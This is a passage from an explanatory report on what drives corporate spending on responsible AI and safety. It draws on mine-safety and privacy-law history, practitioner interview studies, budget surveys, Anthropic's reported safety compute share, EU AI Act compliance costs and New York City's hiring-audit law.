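Mines report injuries and hours worked, so researchers studying the mine-safety law can compare injury rates between owners and years. No AI law yet provides comparable data. Illinois's incident totals will be as hard to interpret as counts of data breaches unless they come with information on how much people used each model and how developers searched for incidents.

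Researchers don't need to wait for the states. Murciano-Goroff studied the security practices of thousands of companies using information that their websites sent to every visitor. A university could similarly try a fixed set of known attacks on every public chatbot each week and record how many days each developer took to block them. This would measure how well developers maintain their misuse filters, but not the security of their model weights, which outsiders can't observe.

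Disclosure also needs readers who can make the company take notice. California and Illinois require developers to publish their safety documents, but mine records were public for a decade before Congress made companies report them to investors. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring listed AI companies to include audit findings in their financial reports. Investors would then react to risks that might cost them money, and some funds would react to other risks on principle.

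Employees may be a better audience for disclosures than customers. The press releases Johnson studied worked where workers had bargaining power. Experienced AI researchers have plenty of bargaining power even without a union, because rival laboratories want to hire them, but they can use it only if they learn what the company has found. A researcher who works on one model may never see the security audit of another, so a heavily redacted summary could leave even the staff uninformed.

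American AI rules fall furthest short on credible inspection. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and owners must publish a record based on the inspectors' findings. No state yet routinely inspects frontier AI developers. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will choose and pay the auditors. The European Union comes closer because its AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

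## What practitioners say wins money for responsible AI

Studies of mines and data breaches can show that companies changed after a law, but not who asked for the money or which argument won. Researchers have put those questions to the people who request funding. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, 106 of which used interviews.

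The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people in industry. All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified, and five of them work at Microsoft, so they know the industry well but are partly reviewing their own work.

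American and European companies dominate the research. The review gives two figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80 percent and 38 percent, but the United States is the most studied country by either count. Sixty-two studies included people from Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also dealt with older forms of AI, such as software that predicts which borrowers will default. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies researchers should study next, so the findings describe banks, hospitals and established technology companies better than they describe frontier developers.

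### Asking for money without seeing the budget

Three interview studies show in more detail how these requests go. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked what helped or hindered responsible AI work inside organisations (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*). Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had persuaded companies to give it more resources (*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*). Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) asked how organisations check their algorithms (*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

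| | Rakova and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hadley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 26, in late 2019 | 16, July to September 2023 | 17, July to September 2023 |
| Where people worked | 19 organisations, mostly in the US | 13 companies | Companies, universities, government and non-profits |
| Their jobs | Product, policy, legal, engineering and others | 10 scientists or engineers, 4 managers or executives, 2 in product roles | Technical staff |
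| How researchers found them | Referrals | Personal networks, social media, referrals | Direct contact, conferences, social media, referrals |

Most of these practitioners believe in the work. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 volunteered to do it outside their official jobs. Wang and colleagues asked specifically about past successes, so they could easily have missed cases where the same argument failed.

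People can also be wrong about why they succeeded. Suppose an engineer shows the executives a newspaper story about a rival's biased hiring tool and gets two more testers. The engineer will probably credit the story, but the finance chief may have approved the hires because it was a good year. Five of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed said there was more money for such work when the economy was strong.

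Few interviewees see the budget. Hadley and colleagues chose to interview technical staff rather than leaders because they wanted people with practical experience. One interviewee in Wang and colleagues' notes says that companies never put explicit numbers on these trade-offs and instead argue about how long a team can work on something. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which arguments staff use, but weak evidence of how much money those arguments bring in.

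Safety budgets leave out work that staff do unpaid. Rakova and colleagues heard of several cases in which a company set up a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Some of the volunteers risked their careers by doing so. When a company starts paying for work like this, its safety spending rises even if the amount of work stays the same.

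### The law as an argument for money

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resist the work when it costs money or delays a launch. Thirteen of Hadley and colleagues' 17 interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and seven said others thought it lost the organisation money by slowing development. People in almost any department will say they need more resources, but responsible AI staff, unlike most others, also have to argue that their work is worth doing at all.

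Deng and colleagues found four main ways staff can seek more support for responsible AI work: making it cheaper, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, or pointing to a law that already applies or soon will. The review calls the last a "powerful lever".

An engineer who asks for €500,000 for bias tests on ethical grounds is competing with every other project for money. If the company's lawyers say it can't legally sell the product in Europe without those tests, an executive who refuses the money is also giving up the European market.

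According to Deng and colleagues, this works best in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have power, because those departments have their own budgets and executives are used to listening to them. A bank's responsible AI team can ask for one more check in an approval process that every model already goes through. A start-up with no compliance staff would have to create the process first, while trying to survive. The review cites only two studies for this, but Hadley and colleagues' interviews support it. Ten of their 17 interviewees said that responsible AI succeeds when it fits into an organisation's existing systems of control, making this the most commonly named factor.

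The evidence that law brings in money is weaker than the word "powerful" suggests. Deng and colleagues cite 11 of the 161 studies for this claim. They also describe research in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Because of these laws, companies there often formally required fairness testing, but they didn't fund it and rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

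Five of Wang and colleagues' interviewees, however, described cases where real or imagined legal risk held back responsible AI work. To find out whether a system treats women or ethnic minorities worse, a company needs to know who belongs to those groups, but some laws restrict collecting or using that information. One interviewee got round the problem by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender. Another said extra rules for low-risk products would add work and achieve little.

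### Bad press and embarrassing documents

All of Wang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned fear of bad press as a motive, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready for meetings. Four years earlier, Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had used a similar tactic, asking coworkers to imagine that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had found out about a problem. Most of the organisations in that study acted only when the media, regulators or other outsiders pushed them.

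Good press seemed to matter much less. The one clear exception was a company that won a public ethics award and then felt obliged to live up to it.

This fear may be greater than the danger, since Home Depot lost no measurable trade after its data breach. But safety budgets depend on what executives expect to happen. An executive who has just read about a rival's scandal may approve money that a careful estimate of lost sales wouldn't justify. Money won this way is also unreliable, because the argument for it weakens as memory of the scandal fades. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees already thought in 2023 that responsible AI was becoming less fashionable.

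Some companies fear what a lawsuit might uncover more than they fear losing it. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. An interviewee at a large entertainment company told Wang and colleagues that even a weak case could reach discovery and reveal embarrassing information.

This gives a company two ways to protect itself. Suppose a team tests a hiring tool and finds that it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The company then has a report that an opposing lawyer could request. It can repair the tool, which makes the report much less damaging, or it can stop testing to avoid creating more such reports. The same interviewee said companies worry that responsible AI work may itself create legal risk.

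A third option is to do the work and hide the results. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees complained that audit paperwork is useless when a company withholds it under legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. Such an audit costs as much as any other and could still lead to repairs, but it puts no outside pressure on the company.

Fear of criticism can also keep companies quiet about good work. An interviewee at a social media company said that it was working on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about the work or introduce anything that would make it visible. The company expected journalists to attack an imperfect effort more than no effort. This fear gives companies a reason to choose work that outsiders can't see, even when a visible safeguard would protect users better. A reporting requirement that covers every company should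 reduce the problem, because a company that publishes its test results would no longer stand out.

### Spending before the law arrives

Deng and colleagues conclude that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside resources before any rules can be enforced. Wang and colleagues' interviewees gave two reasons for going beyond the current law.

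The first argument is that preparing early for regulation may be cheaper. An interviewee in finance said their company already followed much stricter rules than the existing ones because the law might change. But another interviewee in finance said companies have a reason to wait, since a future law might conflict with what they build now.

Both can be right. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a law will require it to monitor its AI systems. Adding monitoring now would cost €2 million, and adding it in a hurry later would cost €5 million. Waiting has an expected cost of €3 million, so the company should add monitoring now. But if there is also a 50 percent chance that the law, if passed, will require a different kind of monitoring, the company may have to pay the €5 million anyway. Adding monitoring now then has an expected cost of €3.5 million, so the company should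 wait. A government can therefore bring forward spending by making the content of a future law clear, even if it can't say exactly when the law will pass.

The second reason is to prevent stricter rules. The interviewee from the entertainment company said that companies that failed to act voluntarily would probably face requirements harder to meet than the voluntary work. A company that expects a law will pay for what the law is likely to require, but one that hopes to prevent a law has more reason to pay for things legislators will notice, such as published principles, and less reason to keep paying once the threat has passed.

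Early spending also complicates before-and-after studies of laws. If a company hires six testers in the year before a law takes effect and none in the year after, a researcher comparing the two years will conclude that the law did nothing. Researchers need to count spending from when companies first expected the law, and interviews may be the only way to find out when that was.

### Many review boards, few outside auditors

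Eight of Hadley and colleagues' 17 interviewees worked in organisations where an internal board reviewed algorithms. The eight included all four interviewees in health and both in finance companies. Five of the boards could stop a project, and three could only advise.

These boards require time as well as salaries. In one finance company, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model but took between two weeks and a month for a complex one. One health organisation's full process could last more than a year.

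None of the organisations had a clear way to tell whether its board was working. Some counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody could say what number would count as success. One interviewee said responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they looked unproductive by the measures companies use for programmers.

External audits were much rarer, and only the interviewees in finance said their organisations used them. Banks already have other people check a model before relying on it, so an outside audit of an AI system is less new to them. Three interviewees outside finance thought audits might be useful, but they and seven others gave reasons why audits were hard to introduce.

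| Reason against external audits or assessments | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Nobody has defined what makes an audit effective | 4 |
| The company believes it doesn't need one | 3 |
| Audits are expensive | 2 |
| The organisation isn't ready for one | 2 |
| People resist audits of the private sector | 2 |
| Legal privilege keeps the results hidden | 1 |

These numbers are too small to rank the reasons, and the interviewees included people from universities and government. Still, only two mentioned the price. A legal duty such as Illinois's makes a company get an audit even if it thinks it doesn't need one, and sets a deadline for the others to get ready. It doesn't resolve the objection, raised by four people, that nobody has defined an effective audit.

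### How vague law gave privacy officers power

Corporate privacy went through a similar change about twenty years earlier. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors at Berkeley, studied it by interviewing chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for a company's handling of personal data. The first part of the research, reported in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, covered officers in the United States whom their peers had identified as leaders. Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain, and conducted more than 100 interviews in all, including some with engineers and regulators.

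In the 1990s, low-level managers with little influence or money usually handled privacy. By the time of the interviews, leading American companies employed senior privacy officers with access to the board and paid for training, certification and specialist lawyers. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, call these resources "relatively massive" and point out that companies committed them without any change in the formal statutes.

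They attribute this partly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, becoming an activist privacy regulator. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and companies cannot list in advance everything the ban covers. According to Rakova and colleagues' summary of the finding, such uncertainty made companies rely on their own experts' judgement, which gave those experts independence and power.

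Suppose a law lists ten steps for handling customer data. A junior employee can check that all ten are done, and a product manager can then ignore that employee. If the law instead bans unfair practices, the manager needs someone who can predict whether the FTC will consider a new feature unfair. That person has to see the feature before launch and talk to regulators and campaigners. They are much harder to overrule because nobody else in the company can say that the feature is safe.

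In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger found that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, two countries with very different laws. Companies in France and Spain mostly ticked boxes. Both countries shared a European legal framework with Germany, so its text alone can't explain the difference. Mulligan and Bamberger told the legal scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that French regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, which left companies' privacy staff with little to interpret. Their research interviews covered only a few countries and mainly companies with a reputation for leadership, so something else about German and American business could also explain the pattern.

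Bamberger and Mulligan list state breach-notification laws among the other forces behind the American change. A privacy officer can show the board a notice as dated, public evidence of a failure, much like the lists of scandals that responsible AI staff now keep. In Computerworld's *IBM exec on breach notification, data security*, Harriet Pearson, then IBM's chief privacy officer, agreed that these laws were making companies more attentive to the risks of holding personal data.

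It is harder to say how much money the notices brought in, because they took effect alongside the FTC's actions, press coverage and European rules on data transfers. The survey *How IT and Infosec Value Privacy* found that a regulator's involvement seemed to raise privacy budgets, but a serious cyber incident by itself did not. Notices may therefore work best when companies expect an official to read them.

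Bamberger and Mulligan's clearest example of a company that changed is Yahoo. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Members of Congress publicly berated the company's leaders, and it faced lawsuits. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The law had not changed, but the company had given its privacy staff more money and authority and started a human rights programme. This is one case, which the researchers chose because it turned out well, but it connects public anger to spending and then to a different decision.

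### The case that privacy compliance became a show

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that giving compliance staff so much freedom mostly served their employers. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, watched demonstrations of those products, and concluded that training courses, audits and paper trails were replacing real protection for customers.

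Waldman's explanation comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination at work. When a law is vague, compliance staff decide what it means. They tend to treat it as a risk to the company, so they produce policies, courses and records that would help defend the company. As more companies adopt the same measures, judges and regulators come to accept them as proof of good behaviour, so companies end up largely deciding for themselves what the law requires.

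Stricter wording doesn't necessarily help. Waldman finds that clear privacy rules often demand procedures, and a company can buy software that produces the required records automatically. A regulator who replaced a vague duty with a detailed list might therefore improve companies' records without improving protection.

Waldman agrees with Bamberger and Mulligan that unclear law gives power to professionals inside the company, and that companies pay for a great deal of compliance work. They disagree about what the professionals do with that power, and both sides interviewed people likely to support their view, such as officers with a reputation for leadership, who will describe the features they stopped, or engineers who had to sit through a pointless course. Settling the matter would require measuring what happened to customers' data, which neither group of interviewees could do.

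Solove, whose company sells privacy training, takes a position between them. In the introduction to a TeachPrivacy interview about Waldman's later book, Solove accepts that privacy law and compliance have serious shortcomings but thinks many of the laws and company programmes do more good than harm.

The American AI laws could lead to either outcome. A frontier developer in California writes its own safety framework, so someone in the company has to decide what to promise. A head of safety could use that role to get into meetings before a launch, as the best privacy officers did, or the company's lawyers could take it over. Under SB 813, courts may consider audits, and judges may give them weight even if they turn out to be superficial, as in the last stage of Edelman's theory.

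Deng and colleagues see signs of the same development in responsible AI. Companies have created specialist jobs, committees and documents, but many of the people doing this work fear it is becoming a box-ticking exercise because they lack the time and staff to do it properly. The review recommends that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found, instead of filling in a fixed template. It also suggests requiring or rewarding what makes this work possible, including dedicated staff and a clear way to raise concerns with senior managers.

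A senior title doesn't guarantee a larger budget or team. In a 2026 post on TeachPrivacy, Solove observes that privacy officers' jobs seem to have grown to include AI, but sees no large increases in their budgets or teams. A company can therefore put a senior person in charge of AI risk just by expanding an existing job, leaving that person less time for privacy.

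## What companies report spending

Solove's impression that AI has brought privacy officers more work but little more money is hard to check, because few surveys cover how much companies spend on responsible AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes one that does. The AI Index team and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many industries and most regions, but not China. They asked how much each organisation expected to invest in putting responsible AI into practice, which could mean hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, or paying lawyers.

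| Company's annual revenue | Expects under $5 million | $5–25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| $1–10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10–30 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Large companies expect to spend more than small ones, but probably a smaller share of their revenue. Among companies with under $1 billion in revenue, 60 percent expected to invest at least $1 million, which is more than 0.1 percent of their revenue. Among the largest companies, 78 percent expected to invest less than $50 million, or under 0.17 percent of revenue, and nearly a fifth expected to invest less than 0.02 percent. A smaller share isn't necessarily neglect, since policies cost about as much to write for 100,000 employees as for 1,000, but testing costs more for a company with more AI systems.

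These figures are what companies expect to spend, which a finance chief can still cut, and they combine legal and engineering costs. A company that pays $4 million for legal advice is counted the same way as one that pays $4 million for security tests.

### More policies, and less confidence

In the same survey, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. More organisations gave the main responsibility for AI governance to a risk and compliance department (19 percent, up from 13) or to specialised AI governance staff (17 percent, up from 14).

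It is much less clear that harm fell. In both years, 8 percent of organisations reported an AI incident. The share that rated their response to incidents as excellent fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 18 percent in 2025. As with data breaches, a steady count could hide an improvement. But a quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, about three times the share that reported one. Many of them must have been crediting the policies with preventing incidents they had no way to count.

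Executives appear to approve of responsible AI more readily than they pay for it. In 2025, 48 percent of respondents named limited resources or budgets as a main obstacle, up from 45 percent, while only 14 percent named a lack of support from executives. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes a similar gap in a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 governance staff in 45 countries, run by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Asked what made AI governance difficult, 32 percent chose budget constraints, 37 percent chose too few resources for the work required, and only 10 percent chose a lack of support from the board.

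The IAPP also asked respondents whether their AI governance budgets were adequate, but the answers measure satisfaction, not spending. A bank's team of forty may consider its budget too small while a retailer's only governance officer is content. The respondents also have an interest in reporting that budgets are too small, as does Credo AI, which produced the report with the IAPP and sells AI governance software.

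An older survey, run in 2023 by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, asked 1,240 people at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue how far their organisation was prepared to lose revenue or accept higher costs for responsible AI. *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* reports that fewer than half thought their organisation was prepared to invest adequately. Eleven of the magazine's 13 experts did not agree that companies were investing enough. Some of the eleven neither agreed nor disagreed, and several said nobody had defined "enough". The later surveys ask different questions, so they can't show whether companies have become more willing to give up revenue since then.

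### Are regulated companies spending because of regulation?

Fuelle and Sentinella find that companies with more revenue, sufficient budgets and greater exposure to regulation tend to have more mature AI governance programmes. These traits can occur together without regulation having brought in the money. A large bank, for example, has strict regulators, high revenue and a compliance department decades older than its AI team. The measure of maturity also favours such companies, because one of its signs is confidence about complying with the EU AI Act. People who work alongside a compliance department are likely to feel more confident, whatever their AI systems do.

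Regional differences in the AI Index survey offer a rough test of the AI Act's influence. Respondents rated their organisations on a four-point scale, from having developed basic practices to running a comprehensive programme. If the Act were the main cause of improvement, Europe should have improved the most.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific, without China | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 |
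| Latin America | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| North America | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Europe improved more than North America, but no more than Asia-Pacific and slightly less than Latin America. The comparison is crude, since a Brazilian company that sells in Europe may have to follow European law, and managers in different countries may grade themselves differently. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the AI Act made European companies improve more than others.

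In the survey, 60 percent of organisations said the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43 percent said the AI Act had. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, was named by 36 percent. Only 12 percent said that none of the listed rules had influenced them. Law clearly affects these decisions, but the answers don't measure how much companies spent as a result, because a company could truthfully name the AI Act after rewriting one policy.

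### Boards that oversee AI and lists that don't exist

Company disclosures cover far more organisations than the surveys do, but they describe activities instead of budgets. The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, has gathered public information on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Its *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) presents the data as a way for investors to compare companies' governance.

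Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of the results, reports that 40 percent of the companies have a board or committee that oversees AI, and fewer than a third have a dedicated governance team. Only 12.4 percent have a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 2.7 percent have a formal register of their AI models. Without a register, a board may not know which models it is overseeing. A register takes months of staff time, far more than adding AI to a committee's agenda, because somebody has to find every model and keep the list up to date.

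This looks like symbolic compliance, but the absence of a practice from public documents is weak evidence that a company doesn't follow it. Investors like to hear about the board, and few ask for a model register, so some companies may keep one without mentioning it. The same caution applies to the 72 percent of companies that report no impact assessment of their AI, and to the finding in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) that none of 200 influential technology companies provided evidence of a comprehensive human rights assessment covering its AI systems.

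### What it costs to comply

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected a supplier to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply with the requirements. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. A company using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. These are forecasts for an average product, made before legislators amended the proposal. They may understate the cost for a start-up with a single product, which can't spread its legal and record-keeping costs over other products.

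Even an accurate compliance cost would not measure safety spending. A recruitment-software company might already spend €100,000 a year on bias tests. If a new law makes it document them at a cost of €40,000, and its accountants also start booking the tests under compliance, it will report a compliance cost of €140,000. Its spending will have risen by only €40,000, and it will have run no extra tests. A rival that previously tested nothing might buy €60,000 of tests because of the same law. The rival would report less than half the compliance cost, even though the law changed its behaviour far more.

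Compliance costs also leave out what a company spends beyond the legal minimum. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025), written for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, simulates two groups of companies. Companies in the first group spend just enough to comply with their industry's rules, while those in the second spend an additional 10 percent of their AI budgets on a fuller programme. Over five simulated years, the second group has up to half as many incidents and a market value up to 4 percent higher.

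Neither result comes from real budgets. PwC based the 10 percent on several sources and its own experience, and it estimated the number of incidents from very little data. The public AI Incident Database received 233 reports in 2024, and roughly a million medium-sized and large organisations use AI, so about 0.02 percent of them had a reported incident. PwC assumed that the database records one in ten publicised incidents, and that there are ten unpublicised incidents for every publicised one. Together, these assumptions raise the rate to about 2 percent a year.

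On those assumptions, the programme is an expensive way to prevent incidents. If 100 companies with AI budgets of $20 million each spend an extra $2 million a year and cut their risk of an incident from 2 to 1 percent, they pay $200 million for each incident they avoid. Most of the financial case must therefore come from the simulation's other benefits, such as greater trust among employees and customers, which don't depend on preventing incidents. PwC sells advice on responsible AI, so it has a financial interest in finding those benefits plausible.

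### The missing test of the European delay

The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026 is an unusually good test of whether the law was driving spending. If companies with hiring or credit systems had been setting aside money only because of the August 2026 deadline, they should have cut or delayed their budgets once it moved. The surveys of AI budgets from 2024 and 2025 are too early to show whether they did.

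Figures on privacy teams also predate the change, but they show why a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. ISACA, an association for technology audit and security workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals in September 2025. The median team had shrunk from eight people to five, according to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*, and half of the respondents expected a smaller budget the following year. ISACA reports that 43 percent considered their privacy budget underfunded. The cuts came while the GDPR, with its large fines, was still in force. If AI governance budgets also turn out to have fallen in late 2026, the cause may be whatever was already shrinking privacy teams.

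European respondents were no more optimistic. ITPro's *26% of privacy professionals expect a “material privacy breach” in 2026* (2026) reports that 54 percent of them expected budget cuts during 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to begin. The approaching AI law evidently did not protect the budgets of the privacy teams that often handle compliance with it. Some companies may have been moving money within the compliance budget from privacy to new AI teams, and others may have been counting on the duties being delayed.

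Privacy budgets had stopped growing even earlier. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) puts the median at $375,000 for the third year in a row, which is a cut after inflation. In the same report, 22 percent of respondents said they were changing their approach to privacy compliance because regulators had acted against someone else. American employers reacted similarly to press releases about their neighbours' fines. This suggests that budgets depend on continued enforcement as well as on the law's text.

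A convincing study of the delay would follow the same companies through 2026 and compare those that sell high-risk systems with those whose AI would never have been subject to the high-risk duties. If only the first group cut its spending after July, the law was probably the reason it had been spending that money.

### Six percent of a week's research computing

Anthropic has published a rare direct figure for the share of a frontier developer's resources that goes to safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

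R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If safety work used 6 percent of the company's computing throughout those six months, that computing cost at most $584 million, and probably much less, because the $9.74 billion also includes salaries. Even a tenth of that limit, $58 million, would be 58 times California's maximum fine for a single violation, so fear of that fine can't be the main reason Anthropic does the work.

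The 6 percent does not apply to everything Anthropic spends on computing, because much of that spending serves customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 6 percent also leaves out safety researchers' salaries, the engineers who protect model weights, and revenue lost to delays. One week may be unrepresentative too, since a large training run would lower the share and safety tests before a release would raise it.

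Safety's share of computing can also change without any change in the safety work. A developer that uses 100 units of computing for research, 6 of them for safety, would double safety's share to 12 percent by cutting its other research from 94 units to 44. If its total computing instead grew fourfold in a year and safety's share fell from 6 to 3 percent, the safety team's computing would still double. The team could then run twice as many tests, but it would have to keep up with a company that was developing new abilities much faster.

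This matters because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of computing for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where a developer would get that computing. Taking it from customers worsens their service without changing the pace of new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait. In Gan's main case, a plan that takes computing from customers and gives safety most of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the plan lowers it to 14 percent. The size of these reductions depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured.

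Securities filings are a natural source of actual sums, since misleading investors is illegal. In its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty allows directors to spend money on safety at shareholders' expense but doesn't set an amount.

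An amendment a week later gave investors much more detail about computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The amendment also warned that Anthropic might "imminently" reach a threshold that its own safety framework sets for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Investors learned of this possible safety obligation from a financial document, and no AI law required the disclosure.

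American accounting rules have no separate category for safety spending. A safety researcher's salary normally counts as research and development, and a compliance lawyer's as administration. A company selling shares may also be reluctant to advertise how much profit it would give up for safety. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's filing downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The same company might stress those costs to a regulator.

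The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but not to say how many people or how much computing they devote to them. Legislators could easily require developers to report these figures yearly, but they would need to define safety work narrowly. Otherwise a developer could double its reported safety staff by counting the engineers who train its model to follow customers' instructions.

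## Mandatory audits of hiring software and online platforms

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, but two earlier laws already require companies to have outsiders audit their software every year. New York City has enforced its rule for hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in 2024. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The laws differ mainly in what the company must do after the audit.

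### What New York asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rule defines that phrase narrowly. The software's result must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. The law therefore doesn't cover a recruiter who gives a software ranking and an interview equal weight.

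An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. In that notice, the employer must let candidates ask for a different selection process, but it can usually refuse.

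The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, fines would total $547,500 a year. An employer that also fails to notify candidates could owe more, because the law treats missing notices as separate violations. The city relies mostly on complaints to find violations, so a job applicant usually has to realise that software assessed them, that the law covered it, and that the employer did not comply.

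### Working out an impact ratio

The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

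American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Many tools score candidates without rejecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers might interview 16 men and 4 women, a ratio of 0.25.

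### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents the way a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students found. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply better to office jobs than to shops or warehouses.

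The students found audits at 18 employers (5 percent) and notices at 13 (3 percent). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

A missing audit has at least seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept it private, emailed its notices to applicants, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are violations, so the missing audits don't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

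The magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them, and two produced audits that the students had missed. The other employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It complied without testing anything, much like the managers who planned fewer uses of AI after reading about a proposed law.

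An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a posted ratio of 0.67 as evidence. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's maximum fine. The settlement they cite, $365,000 over software that rejected older applicants, was smaller than that maximum, but the employer had to pay it. By contrast, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 almost two years after it took effect.

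### What the auditors saw

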